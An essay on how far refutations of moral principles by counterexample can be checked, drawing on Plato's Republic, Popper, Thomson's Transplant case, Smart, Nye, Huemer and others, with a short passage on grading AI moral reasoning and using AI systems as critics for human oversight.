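# Counterexamples and Inconsistency Proofs in Ethics: How Far Moral Refutations Can Be Checked

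## What it means to check a moral claim

Moral philosophers spend much of their time trying to refute general claims about right and wrong, mostly in one of two ways. They describe a case that the claim gets wrong, or they show that someone who accepts the claim also holds beliefs inconsistent with it. Both methods appear within a few pages of each other in the first book of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from around 380 BCE in which Socrates and several acquaintances try to define justice.

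Socrates asks Cephalus, a rich old merchant, what good his money has done him. Cephalus answers that it has spared him from cheating people and from dying in debt to a god or a man. Socrates takes this as a definition of justice, as telling the truth and paying back what one has received, and tests it with a case. Suppose a man borrows weapons from a sane friend, who then goes mad and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that the man ought not to return them and would not be acting justly if he did. Cephalus agrees, and Socrates concludes that the definition is wrong.

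That short exchange contains most of the vocabulary the subject needs. A *moral principle* is a general claim about which acts or outcomes are right, wrong, better or worse; here, that paying back what one has received is just. A *case verdict* is a moral judgment about one described case, real or imagined; here, that returning the weapons would be unjust. A *counterexample* is a case that a principle covers and about which it gives the wrong verdict. One can also write out Cephalus's trouble as a list:

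1. It is always just to pay back what one has received.
2. Returning the weapons to the mad friend is paying back what one has received.
3. Returning the weapons to the mad friend is not just.

These claims form an *inconsistent set*, which means that at least one of them must be false. Calling the case a counterexample goes further, because it means that claim 3 is true and claim 1 is false. Socrates and Cephalus both reject claim 1, but as McAleer points out in *Fathers and Sons*, Cephalus had other replies. He could have changed his mind about the weapons, denied that his definition implied anything about them, or asked why a definition of justice cannot have exceptions.

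Polemarchus holds that justice is benefiting friends and harming enemies. He also grants that people count as friends those they think are good, that they are often mistaken about this, and that good people do no injustice. Socrates concludes that it will be just for a poor judge of character to harm people who have done nothing wrong. Polemarchus protests that the reasoning can't be right. He sees that he must give something up before he knows what, and he revises his account of friendship only after some prompting. In the revised account, a friend must actually be good as well as seem so.

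### Finding a flaw and confirming one

Finding a flaw in a moral view means coming up with a case or a combination of claims that seems to count against it. Confirming the flaw means judging, once someone else has presented that case or combination, whether it really does count against the view. Cephalus needed Socrates to think of the case of the mad friend, but he apparently needed no help judging it once he had heard it.

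The philosopher of science Karl Popper made a similar distinction for scientific theories in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He separated conceiving an idea from the methods of examining it, and held that there is no logical method of having new ideas. The idea for a counterexample may likewise come from long study, luck or a wish to embarrass an opponent, but where it came from does not affect whether the counterexample works.

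A counterexample can be much harder to find than to confirm, and the clearest illustration comes from outside ethics. WritePhilosophy's *Counterexamples*, a guide for students, retells the story of Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 published a paper of about 900 words against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of the simpler cases that followed Gettier's own, a woman named Aisha has a watch that has always been reliable. It stops at 1:03 in the morning without her noticing. At 1:03 that afternoon someone asks her the time, and she looks at the watch and says it is 1:03. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people will not say that she knew the time. According to the guide, the definition had stood for over two thousand years, but a reader who would never have thought of the watch case can see why it counts against the definition in under a minute.

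Checking is often easier than finding, but not always. In computer science, a search for numbers that solve a set of equations may take very long, while anyone can substitute the proposed numbers and see whether they work. For other problems, checking is harder. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Ethics could contain both kinds of problem. Stating a moral principle takes little effort, yet people have argued for centuries over whether particular principles are true. So even if someone finds and describes a flaw, other people may not be able to confirm it easily.

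### Popper's asymmetry

Confirming a flaw in a principle also differs logically from confirming that the principle has none. No list of instances, however long, entails a general claim such as "every swan is white", because after a thousand white swans the next could still be black. But one swan of another colour entails that the claim is false. Logicians call this inference *modus tollens*: if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Here A is "every swan is white" and B is "this swan is white".

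Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. He wrote that general statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". He concluded that a theory belongs to empirical science if experience could refute it, whether or not experience could prove it.

Since the asymmetry depends on a claim's form, not its subject, it holds for moral principles too. If anything, they are harder to prove by instances, because they also cover imagined cases, and nobody can work through all of those. WritePhilosophy compares "Murder is morally impermissible" with "All ravens are black". One permissible murder would disprove the first, as one white raven would disprove the second. But many people use "murder" to mean wrongful killing, and in that sense there could not be a permissible murder, so the claim would have no possible counterexamples and would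 rule nothing out.

Popper separated the logic of refutation from its practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* states his logical point as one about a single *genuine* counter-instance, and a reported counter-instance may not be genuine. An observer may have misjudged the colour of the swan, or the bird may not be a swan. Before a report of a black swan can refute anything, investigators have to accept it. Popper compared their decision to a jury's verdict, which follows a procedure and rests on evidence but may be wrong, and which a later court may overturn. He also conceded that a determined defender can always escape refutation by adding an assumption made up for the purpose, adjusting a definition, or refusing to accept the observation. In response, he proposed rules of scientific method that forbid such escapes.

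A counterexample refutes a moral principle by the same logic as a scientific theory, but it is not checked in the same way. Popper required that the reports scientists use to refute theories be open to testing by other people, and someone who doubts the black swan can go and look at it. Someone who doubts the counterexample of the mad friend has nothing to look at. They can think about the case again and ask others what they think of it, but how much that resembles looking at a swan is disputed.

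### The strong thesis

Philosophers and students often have the impression that moral criticism is more secure than moral theory. In its strong form, the idea is that anyone shown a refutation of a moral view can confirm the refutation at once, while nobody can confirm a positive moral verdict, meaning a claim that some principle is true or that some act is right or wrong.

The logic just described is one respectable reason for believing it. Another is that a good counterexample can win agreement at once. Cephalus gives way in a sentence, and WritePhilosophy advises students to look for cases that produce this immediate and firm agreement, clear enough to overturn a long-standing theory. Positive theories have not won such agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes a continuing dispute among utilitarians, who judge acts by the good and bad they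 bring about, followers of Immanuel Kant, and philosophers who deny that there are any true general principles. The same entry treats it as normal to reject a moral theory because it has particular implications that people cannot accept on reflection.

A further reason is that a refutation seems to presuppose little. Socrates believed that there is a truth about justice, but as McAleer observes, his method of cross-examination does not depend on that belief, because it tests whether a person's view is consistent with their other beliefs. Someone who thinks that morality is a matter of opinion can still see that Cephalus cannot consistently hold all three claims on the list.

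Later in the same book of the *Republic*, an angry visitor, Thrasymachus, accuses Socrates of asking questions because that is easier than answering them, and demands that he say what justice is. A defender of the strong thesis would agree that asking questions is easier, and add that it is also the job whose results other people can check.

The thesis faces two difficulties. The first is that it goes well beyond Popper's asymmetry, which depends on whether a claim is general or singular, not on whether it is positive or critical. "Some lies are permissible" is a positive moral claim, yet a single permissible lie would establish it, and no number of wrongful lies would refute it. "He was right to keep the weapons" is also positive, but it is singular, so the logic of general statements doesn't explain why it should be impossible to confirm.

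The other difficulty is that Socrates' refutation contains a positive moral verdict, claim 3, that a particular act would not be just. If nobody can confirm positive verdicts, nobody can confirm claim 3, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to confirm that claim 1 is false. A defender might reply that people confirm only that Cephalus cannot consistently hold both his principle and his verdict on the weapons. That is a weaker result, and it would leave Cephalus free to keep the principle and hand the weapons back.

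### Three kinds of check

We need to say what a person confirms when they confirm a flaw. The three claims about the weapons each need a different check, and a person might be able to make one check but not the others.

The *logical check* is whether the conclusion follows, or whether the claims really are inconsistent. For the weapons this is immediate, and a logician who knew nothing about friendship or madness could do it. Other cases are harder. At one point Socrates argues that whoever is good at guarding a thing is also good at stealing it, that the just man is good at guarding money, and that the just man is therefore a kind of thief. The argument is invalid, because a man who has the skill to steal need not be a thief, but it leaves Polemarchus saying that he no longer knows what he meant. Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, comments that the fallacy is intentional and that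 Aristotle answered it by distinguishing an ability from a settled habit. The agreed way to expose mistakes of this sort is to give an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. WritePhilosophy gives one for the pattern "if X then Y; Y; therefore X": if unicorns exist then the moon orbits the earth, the moon orbits the earth, therefore unicorns exist. Anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion has to give up the pattern.

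The *descriptive check* tests whether the words of the principle fit the case, which for the weapons is the question about claim 2. When Polemarchus takes over, he offers the poet Simonides' saying that it is just to render to each his due. Socrates brings back the mad friend and suggests that the weapons are in a sense due to him, since he deposited them. Polemarchus agrees, but explains that friends owe each other good and never harm, so a man who makes a harmful repayment to a friend is not rendering what is due. On this reading, "due" does not cover handing back the weapons, so the case no longer counts against the saying, even though the facts are the same and neither man has changed his mind about what to do with the weapons. The check comes down to the meaning of words in an imagined case, where the teller can stipulate the facts, but in a real case the checker must also get the facts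 right.

The *moral check* is whether the case verdict is correct. Socrates gives no argument for his. He says that everyone would presumably admit it, and Cephalus tells him that he is right. Most readers will agree, and McAleer is probably correct that people tend to be surer of such particular judgments than of general principles. But being sure of a judgment doesn't make it correct. The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning reports that people asked to defend their moral intuitions often find nothing to say, and that judgments about hypothetical cases shift with the order in which people see them, even among professional philosophers. Some cases are also much clearer than others. In *The Counterexample Game*, which opens with the same story of the borrowed weapon, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) found that their raters all accepted some proposed counterexamples to everyday definitions but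 disagreed about others. Those definitions mostly concerned ordinary words such as "game" and "neighbor", where less is at stake than in a judgment of right and wrong.

These distinctions bear on AI because companies now use language models in roles such as companionship and medical advice, where the models' moral judgments affect people and there is no agreed way to grade them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) says that morally charged decisions "cannot be checked against an answer key". It adds that debate between AI systems, which other researchers have proposed as a way of overseeing them, also needs a known right answer to validate its results. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, likewise describes a lack of broadly applicable reference data for normative ethics. Researchers can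 still grade parts of the reasoning. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), raters scored whether a specific precept followed from an abstract moral value, and separately whether the reasoning that applied a precept was correct. Henselmans and colleagues questioned nine models about the arguments they had given on 200 moral dilemmas, and report that the procedure catches self-contradiction and false premises without anyone first deciding which answer to the dilemma is right. An AI system that acted as a *critic*, reporting flaws in a view without stating its own, might therefore produce something that people could grade. If an AI system had told Cephalus that justice requires keeping the weapons, he would have had to trust it or work the matter out for himself. If a critic had told him that his own rule requires handing weapons to a madman, which he had just called unjust, he could have checked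 this by going back over what he had said.

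## The parts of a counterexample and what can be checked in each

A counterexample works as a short argument. Against a principle that forbids something, it runs like this:

1. Every act of kind F is wrong.
2. This act is of kind F.
3. This act is not wrong.
4. So it is false that every act of kind F is wrong.

The logical check is easy, since line 4 plainly follows from lines 2 and 3. A checker also has to know exactly what line 1 means, whether the act is of kind F, whether the case could happen, whether its description leaves out anything that matters, and whether line 3 is true.

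All of these cause problems in the Transplant case. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) describes a surgeon with five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he refuses. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway.

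Philosophers use the case against principles such as "always do whatever saves the most lives". This one requires something instead of forbidding it, so the lines change a little:

1. Everyone ought always to do whatever saves the most lives.
2. Operating on the young man would save the most lives.
3. It is not true that the surgeon ought to operate.
4. So line 1 is false.

Line 3 is weaker than the judgment of Thomson's respondents, who said that the surgeon may not operate. The principle is refuted even if he just doesn't have to.

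### What the principle means

"Always do whatever saves the most lives" is ambiguous in two ways. It could refer to the act that will in fact save the most lives or to the one the surgeon has most reason to expect will do so. It could also be an absolute rule or a pro tanto principle, on which saving more lives always counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. *Critical Thinking*, a set of lecture notes for an introductory ethics course, illustrates the second ambiguity with the claim that adultery is always wrong. Suppose Mary can save an innocent person's life only by committing adultery. Many people would take this case to refute the absolute rule. But someone who holds only that adultery always counts against an act can agree that Mary should go ahead, because saving a life counts for more. The notes warn that a person who begins with the absolute rule may shift to the milder one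 when presented with the case.

Thomson discusses a harder example. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley cases, asked why the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five workmen and into one. Part of her answer, as Thomson reconstructs it, was that killing five is worse than killing one. Thomson then supposes that the surgeon poisoned the five patients himself to inherit from them, and now regrets it. If they die, he will have killed five people, but if he operates, he will have killed only one. Foot's principle seems to imply that he should operate, but Thomson thinks he plainly must not.

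One could conclude that the principle is false. Thomson prefers to say that it only ranks acts as better or worse, and that such a ranking doesn't by itself settle what anyone may do. She also considers a reworded principle about choices between killing five and killing one "here and now", which doesn't apply to the surgeon because he did the poisoning last autumn. People who agree about the facts and about what the surgeon should do could still choose different responses, and they would disagree only about what the principle meant.

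Rewording a principle leaves the old version refuted, but it limits what a counterexample can achieve, because the new version has to be tested separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, classic utilitarianism combined many logically independent claims. Each objection led some utilitarians to drop some of those claims and keep the central one. Anyone checking a counterexample should therefore settle the principle's wording before hearing the case.

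### Whether the case falls under the principle

Operating saves five people and kills one, so it seems to produce a net gain of four lives. Defenders of the principle reply that this count leaves out later deaths. If the news got out, people would stay away from hospitals, and some would die of treatable illnesses. Five such deaths would outweigh the gain. If the principle is about expected results, even a small risk of exposure matters. For example, if exposure would lead to a thousand deaths, the surgeon can expect to save lives by operating only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 250. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* objects more generally that supposed refutations of consequentialism often assume its followers care only about immediate consequences.

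Someone with no opinion about what the surgeon should do could settle this dispute if given the facts, so it is not a moral dispute. In an imagined case, the critic can supply those facts. One longer version adds that the five will recover fully, that the source of the organs will stay secret, that nobody will catch or punish the surgeon, and that he knows all this with high probability. These stipulations make line 2 true.

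In *Counterintuitive intuitions*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2006), quotes that version and thinks it still fails. The five patients could agree to draw lots, and the loser, who would have died anyway, would give his healthy organs to the other four. Those four and the young man would live, which makes five survivors, the same number as if the surgeon had killed the young man. This might work in Thomson's version, since the patient with the failing heart may have the two lungs and two kidneys that the others need. A reader replied under the post that the story guarantees that the young man is a match for each of the five, not that the five match one another. The version Quiggin quotes also states that there is no other way to save any of them, which seems to rule out the lottery.

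But suppose the lottery is available. The two plans then save equally many lives, so the principle permits killing the young man without requiring it. The principle no longer conflicts with the weak verdict in line 3, that the surgeon doesn't have to operate, but it still conflicts with the stronger verdict of Thomson's respondents, that he may not operate. So adding an alternative that the critic overlooked can change which verdict would refute the principle.

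### Stipulations and far-fetched cases

A critic who stipulates that nobody will find out cannot make readers believe it while they judge the case. This is the main complaint about Transplant in *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), a blog post by a defender of the view. Killing a patient for his organs seems reckless, and stipulating that it "really is" for the best does not remove people's aversion to recklessness. Readers who object to the killing may be judging a surgeon who gambles with other people's lives rather than the one the critic described. The blogger adds that real cases in which an act has the best expected results and still seems repugnant on reflection are much harder to find than most people realize. Quiggin similarly suspects that, because we know that letting doctors kill people for their organs would be a very bad idea, no number of assumptions will shake that belief.

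*What a way to go*, another defence of the life-saving verdict, retells the story so that the stipulations are easier to accept. God offers someone a choice between two worlds and will wipe their memory afterwards. At first the person chooses by pressing one of two buttons. Then God replaces the buttons with a length of razor-sharp wire. Putting the wire in the dumpster brings about one world, and fixing it in the right place kills a passer-by and saves five people. The post argues that nothing relevant has changed between the buttons and the wire, and that common sense arguably favours saving the five.

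The retelling removes the worry about scandal, but it also replaces a doctor's patient with a passer-by, so someone who answers differently about the two stories may be responding to doctors' duties rather than the consequences. One commenter on Quiggin's post defended stipulations as a way to keep out stray thoughts so that people can find out which principles they really believe. That works only if readers do keep them out. A critic could test this by asking readers what they think would happen after the operation before asking whether the surgeon should perform it.

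Philosophers have used much stranger cases than Transplant. Improbable Research's *Conceivabilism, inconceivabilism and someone with 200 arms and legs* (2015), an item on Jakob Elster's paper *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, mentions people with a spare pair of eyes in their shoulders. Many moral principles, unlike "all swans are white", cover imagined cases, and *Critical Thinking* explains why with the example of promises. Someone who holds that breaking a promise always counts against an act means that there could not be a broken promise with nothing wrong about it, rather than summarizing the promises people have broken so far.

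Some people mean their moral principles only as guides to living in this world. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers, a question-and-answer site, distinguishes unlikely events in the world we know from cases set in a different kind of world, which lie outside the scope of such principles. Derek Parfit, quoted in *Experiment THIS!*, similarly distinguished "deeply impossible" cases, which break the laws of nature, from cases that are merely technically impossible. Restricting a principle to the familiar world is a legitimate reply to far-fetched cases, but the principle then no longer explains what makes acts right in general.

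Harman (2015), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, points out that the organ case is simple, involves no science fiction, and resembles something that could happen. She also argues that the fact that some readers have no view about an odd case does not show that nobody could have a justified one. Her defence fits the short version of Transplant better than the long one, because it is easy to imagine a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs, but not one who knows that a whole operating team will keep the secret.

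*Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* goes further and defends the use of impossible cases. One is the utility monster, a creature that gets so much more well-being out of everything than anyone else does that utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give it all they own. The paper argues that the objection would survive a proof that no such creature could exist, because the objection is that utilitarianism gives the wrong answer about the monster. In a simpler example, a theory permits anyone who sees a square circle to torture a child for a little pleasure. The theory is clearly false, even though nobody could see a square circle.

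That argument is persuasive when only the facts of a case are impossible. But the paper also allows creatures that are, by stipulation, morally obliged to torture or to violate rights, and uses them against every theory made up of general principles. Because the critic stipulates the verdict as well as the facts in these cases, a checker has nothing left to judge.

A different doubt concerns the step from imaginary cases to real ones. *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* raises the worry that two cases may share every feature that explained the verdict on the first and still differ in some other way that matters. This is less of a problem for using Transplant as a counterexample than for using it to decide how to run a hospital. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) borrows a distinction from social science between internal validity, roughly whether a study supports its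 conclusion about the setting it examined, and external validity, whether the conclusion carries over to other settings. If a principle covers imaginary cases, a critic can refute it with one of them without needing external validity.

### Whether the verdict is right

Even if everyone agrees on the wording and accepts the stipulations, line 3 still has to be true. Thomson reports that people agree about Transplant, but as Harman observes, the premise of such an argument is a claim about the case, not a claim that everyone accepts it. The premise here is that the surgeon doesn't have to operate, meaning that he does nothing wrong if he lets the young man go home. Like Socrates' verdict on the weapons, this is a positive moral verdict, and according to the strong thesis, nobody can confirm such verdicts.

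Thomson's own argument against Foot depends on such a verdict and is no more secure than it. Foot explained why the surgeon may not operate by saying that killing one is worse than letting five die. Thomson asks about a bystander who sees the runaway trolley after its driver has fainted and who could throw a switch to turn it. If he throws the switch he kills one person, and if he does nothing he lets five die. On Foot's principle he may not throw it. Thomson thinks he may, so she rejects the principle. She acknowledges that this is her own feeling about the case and that she is "taking" the contrary verdict to be false. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she later no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and argues that this later view is mistaken.

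The dependence is general, because refuting a claim means establishing its negation. The negation of "everyone ought always to do whatever saves the most lives" is "sometimes a person doesn't have to do what saves the most lives", which is a substantive moral claim that some utilitarians deny. Anyone who confirms the refutation also confirms that claim. The only people who could accept it without a positive moral view are those who think nothing is ever morally required, and they already reject the principle without the surgeon case. So the strong thesis cannot be right about counterexamples.

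### What a checker can still confirm

A person can confirm that a principle and a verdict are incompatible without deciding which is wrong. According to Harman, readers who accept a premise can go on to the conclusion, while those who don't can still accept that *if* the premise is true, the conclusion is true. For Transplant, the conditional is that if the surgeon doesn't have to operate, the life-saving principle is false. A utilitarian can accept this and infer that the surgeon should operate.

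Harman gives the example of Peter Singer, who argued that if we have a duty to save a drowning child even when it means muddying a suit, we also have a duty to give a lot of money to famine relief. Some readers accept this conditional but are sure that they have no such duty to give, so they conclude that a passer-by doesn't have to save the child. They may or may not have good grounds for that conclusion, but they and Singer can still agree on the conditional, as can someone who would never have thought of the example.

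Even a successful refutation may prove less than it seems to. *One counterexample is enough* argues against the claim that a justified preference for one act over another always requires judging that its consequences are better. The proposed counterexample is a person who discovers something relevant missing from their picture of the world. The author says this person can justifiably prefer to add it without comparing consequences, because knowingly leaving it out would be defective. The first person to reply challenged this verdict, asking "Defective how?" and suggesting that leaving it out might be better if the consequences were better. Another reader pointed out that refuting a premise doesn't make the conclusion false, and the author agreed. Likewise, if Transplant refutes the principle that one must always save the most lives, saving the most lives may still be right in nearly every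 case.

A critic can also choose which case to use, and *Critical Thinking* advises finding one that is as uncontroversial as possible. It considers the claim that killing someone who wants to live always counts as a wrong, even if other things can outweigh it. It suggests killing a guilty attacker in self-defence as a counterexample, rather than executing a serial killer, because more people reject capital punishment than reject self-defence.

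Schechter's *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief* helps to explain why the choice matters. Some moral questions are easy, such as whether to set a cat on fire. In difficult ones, considerations pull in different directions and it isn't clear how to weigh them, even when all the non-moral facts are known. Schechter argues that people who judge a difficult case for themselves are justified in their belief only if they have some appreciation, perhaps tacit, of which considerations matter and how they bear on the case, or at least a justified impression of this. They cannot infer a verdict directly from the description, although they may rely on testimony or on a good record of past judgments. In some easy cases, direct inference may be all right. For example, if an act will obviously cause a great deal of suffering and the alternatives will not, a person can perhaps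 infer that it is at least pro tanto wrong. People may therefore be justified in accepting an easy counterexample even if they could neither have invented it nor explained the verdict.

Most people answer Transplant at once, but it sets one life against five, as do the runaway trolleys that Schechter lists among the difficult cases. The stipulations make it harder. Each one that guarantees that operating saves the most lives also removes a reason for leaving the young man alone, eventually leaving readers with only a choice between one killing and five deaths. The verdict is therefore least easy in the version that most clearly falls under the principle. A similar problem limits how far critics can rely on easy cases in general, since serious moral theories mostly agree about cases like burning cats, and the cases that divide them tend to be hard. Ward notes in *Imaginary Scenarios, Black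 Boxes and Philosophical Method* that people who cannot agree on such basic judgments often feel forced to declare an impasse.

The critic's other advantage comes from Popper's asymmetry, since one correct verdict is enough to refute a principle. Suppose a person judges cases correctly 95 times in 100 and the errors are independent. A single verdict has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but the chance that a hundred verdicts are all right is about 0.6 per cent. However, a critic who tests a true principle against a hundred cases should expect about five apparent counterexamples, all of them mistaken. It is therefore safer to choose a case because its verdict is clear than because its verdict conflicts with the principle.

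Who has this advantage depends on the form of the claim. A permissible killing, such as one in self-defence, establishes one claim and refutes another:

| Claim | Can one case establish it? | Can one case refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| All killing is wrong | No | Yes, a permissible killing |
| Some killing is permissible | Yes, a permissible killing | No |
| All killing is permissible | No | Yes, a wrongful killing |
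| Some killing is wrong | Yes, a wrongful killing | No |

An absolute pacifist cannot refute the view that some killing is permissible with a single case, and would have to show that every possible killing is wrong. A single case can neither establish nor refute some other moral claims, such as the claim that for every promise there is some emergency that would justify breaking it. One justifiably broken promise does not establish this claim, because it covers every promise. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no emergency could justify breaking some particular promise, which is itself a universal claim.

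## Keeping the principle and rejecting the verdict on the case

Someone who agrees that Transplant conflicts with the life-saving principle can keep the principle and conclude that the surgeon should operate. Philosophers call accepting an unwelcome implication of a principle *biting the bullet*. It removes the inconsistency as completely as giving up the principle would, so someone checking only for contradictions has no objection to it. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the principle deserves more trust than the verdict that the surgeon should not operate.

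### Smart and the sheriff

J. J. C. Smart, a defender of utilitarianism, openly accepted its unwelcome conclusion about one case and explained how it felt to do so. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he discusses a case that H. J. McCloskey had published ten years earlier, in which the sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. Smart begins with the reply that utilitarians also give to Transplant, that discovery could do more harm than the killing prevents. But he concedes that McCloskey can always strengthen the story, for example by giving the sheriff first-rate evidence that nobody will find out. He also thinks that judging rules instead of single acts does not avoid the problem, because an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one. So if utilitarianism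 is correct, the sheriff in the strengthened story must frame the man.

McCloskey had written that, as far as he knew, Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian who was "happy" to accept this. Smart objects to the word, because even in his most utilitarian moods he is not happy about the conclusion, and he hopes that no such situation will ever arise. He adds that we would probably dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do what the sheriff must do, since anyone that tough could do terrible things when tempted to act wrongly. A utilitarian can use this to explain readers' revulsion, since they may be condemning the sheriff's character rather than his act.

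Smart also says that the opposite conclusion is very unpalatable, since it means that one must sometimes choose the greater misery, such as the painful deaths of hundreds of people. This is a fair point, but it is a reaction to the same case, so it is the kind of evidence McCloskey was using. Smart knows that his own feelings conflict. He is inclined to test his feelings about cases against the general principle and to attribute anti-utilitarian feelings to childhood conditioning, but he admits that his approval of the principle may come from conditioning too. He thinks it possible that no ethical theory would fit all the attitudes of even one person.

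Bernard Williams, who wrote the other half of the book, thought that philosophers should first ask, "do you really accept utilitarianism's way of looking at the question?" He used examples to show what living by utilitarian ideas would involve, as well as to elicit verdicts. Someone might agree with Smart about what the sheriff should do and still object to treating the innocent man's death as just one more harm to add up.

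### The case for trusting principles

Howard Nye argues for the preference that Smart described mostly as a feeling. In *Directly Plausible Principles*, a chapter of *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (edited by Daly, 2015), he calls a principle *directly plausible* if it seems true considered by itself, apart from what it implies and what implies it. A principle can seem plausible because people misunderstand it, so it needs careful clarification first. Once people have clarified a principle and its rivals, Nye holds, they should not reject the most plausible one merely because it conflicts with their intuitions about cases. On his view, cases can suggest principles and help people see what a principle amounts to, but they are not data that the principle has to fit.

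Nye's main argument uses characters whose intuitions are plainly corrupt. An English aristocrat beats his peasants for trivial reasons but treats other aristocrats with great care. He finds it plausible that there is less reason not to beat someone who isn't a gentleman. When asked what makes someone a gentleman, he has to answer parentage, education and manners. He now finds it more plausible that these have no bearing on the reasons against hurting a person. The old principle still fits far more of his verdicts, however, and if he may keep it for that reason, his prejudices will override the scrutiny that exposed them. Thinking about more cases might not help, because the same prejudice could affect his verdicts on those too.

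In *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with John Rawls, people adjust their principles and verdicts to each other until they fit. Nye objects when people use this method to replace a more plausible principle with one that fits more of their verdicts.

The story is persuasive partly because readers are already sure that beating the peasants is wrong, which is itself a verdict about a case. Suppose instead that a slaveholder's son accepts the general principles he grew up with but cannot believe that it is right to whip one particular woman. His verdict is better than his principles, and advice to distrust it would do harm. Nye could reply that the son's principles would not survive clarification either. That may be true, but the son could see what is wrong with the whipping years before he sees what is wrong with the principles.

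In his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*, Peter Unger argued that distorted intuitions lead people to underestimate their duties to distant strangers. Nye compares two cases from this debate. Pond is Peter Singer's case of the drowning child, with $200 shoes at stake instead of a suit. In Unger's Envelope, you can send $200 to aid organizations, which could be expected to do even more to save lives. Most people think it wrong to let the child drown but not wrong to keep the $200. Unger considers the second judgment distorted.

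Finding a distorting influence does not by itself show which verdict to give up. Nye points out that emotion probably explains why people are strict about Pond. Anyone who discarded verdicts with an emotional origin would keep the lenient verdict on Envelope and drop the duty to save the child. Nye thinks we have to decide between the verdicts using the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong not to prevent serious harm to someone when you could do so with a relatively trivial sacrifice.

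Nye's position depends on distinguishing cases that clarify a principle from cases that merely conflict with it. He illustrates clarification with a case from Singer and Unger. One child is drowning near you and another across a stream, near someone else. If you each saved one child, you would each lose only a pair of shoes. But the other person walks away, and saving the second child would also cost you your $200 jacket. Some people hold that nobody has to do more because others have failed to do their share. Nye thinks the case makes this principle less plausible by showing how petty it is.

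An opponent of utilitarianism can say the same about Transplant. "Always do whatever saves the most lives" stops sounding humane once people realize that it can require cutting up a patient who came in for a check-up. Nye's test is whether the principle seems less plausible in itself after one has considered the case. People can apply this test only to their own reactions, and they may get different results. Nye's method therefore supports keeping the life-saving principle only for people who still find it the most plausible after they have seen from the case what it means.

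Michael Huemer gives neither principles nor verdicts automatic priority. In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005), he argues that we may reasonably assume that things are as they appear unless there are grounds for doubt. He defines an intuition as how something seems when we think about it, before any reasoning. Intuitions deserve more weight if they are stronger, more widely shared, simpler in content or less open to bias. For example, he says that everyone would turn a runaway trolley away from five people if the other track led only to a pile of sand. That verdict has more weight than the one that we may turn it towards a single person.

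One of Huemer's examples of an intuition is that it is unjust to punish a person for a crime he did not commit. This claim is general, simple and widely shared. The objection to Smart can therefore rest on a principle instead of a reaction to one unusual case, so he cannot answer it by advising us to trust principles over verdicts. But he already grants that framing the man is unjust, and says that the sheriff ought to be unjust. To contradict him, a critic needs the stronger principle that nobody may ever commit an injustice, however many deaths it would prevent, and that principle is much less obvious.

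### The case for trusting verdicts

Frances Kamm gives verdicts the larger role. According to Nye, a critic of her method, she spends most of two long books working out which principles would fit her intuitions about many cases. For instance, she uses variants of Pond and Envelope to arrive at the principle that physical nearness in itself affects our duty to help. In defence, she suggests that we are beings with a location, who each see the world from where we stand. Nye replies that a slaveholder could defend the importance of skin colour in the same way, by saying that persons are coloured beings. He finds distance in itself as implausible a moral factor as skin colour.

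The parody shows that Kamm's explanation is thin, but it does not show that her verdicts are wrong. A defender could say that the verdicts are evidence for the principle, and that a good explanation may come later. Nye himself praises her rigour and agrees that people may not know the best principles until they have considered many cases. But if people are strict about Pond only because a nearby child holds their attention, a principle that fits their verdicts will reproduce that bias. Further cases will not reveal the bias if it affects them too. A reader can check that Kamm's principle fits her verdicts, but would need some other reason to believe the principle.

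Another defence of verdicts imitates G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands. If there were no external world, he would not have hands; he does have hands; so there is an external world. Moore did not have to say which premise of the sceptic's argument was false. It was enough that he was more certain of something incompatible with the sceptic's conclusion. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, examines a moral version:

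1. If moral error theory is true, there is nothing wrong with torturing a child for amusement.
2. It is wrong to torture a child for amusement.
3. So moral error theory is false.

Error theory is the view that moral language describes acts as having properties, such as wrongness, that nothing has. An opponent of utilitarianism could likewise argue that they are more certain that the surgeon may not kill the young man than they could be of any theory that implies otherwise.

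McPherson thinks such arguments are considerably less promising in ethics than against Moore's own opponents. A person's confidence is some indication that they have good evidence, but it can also come from wishful thinking. It once seemed obvious that a brick is solid all the way through, but physicists found that it is mostly empty space. McPherson therefore compares the common-sense claim with its rival on several points besides confidence. He asks whether people without philosophical training accept the rival, how much else they would have to stop believing if it were true, and how well each claim fits our ordinary ways of gaining knowledge. He also asks whether there is a credible explanation of why a claim would seem true even if it were false.

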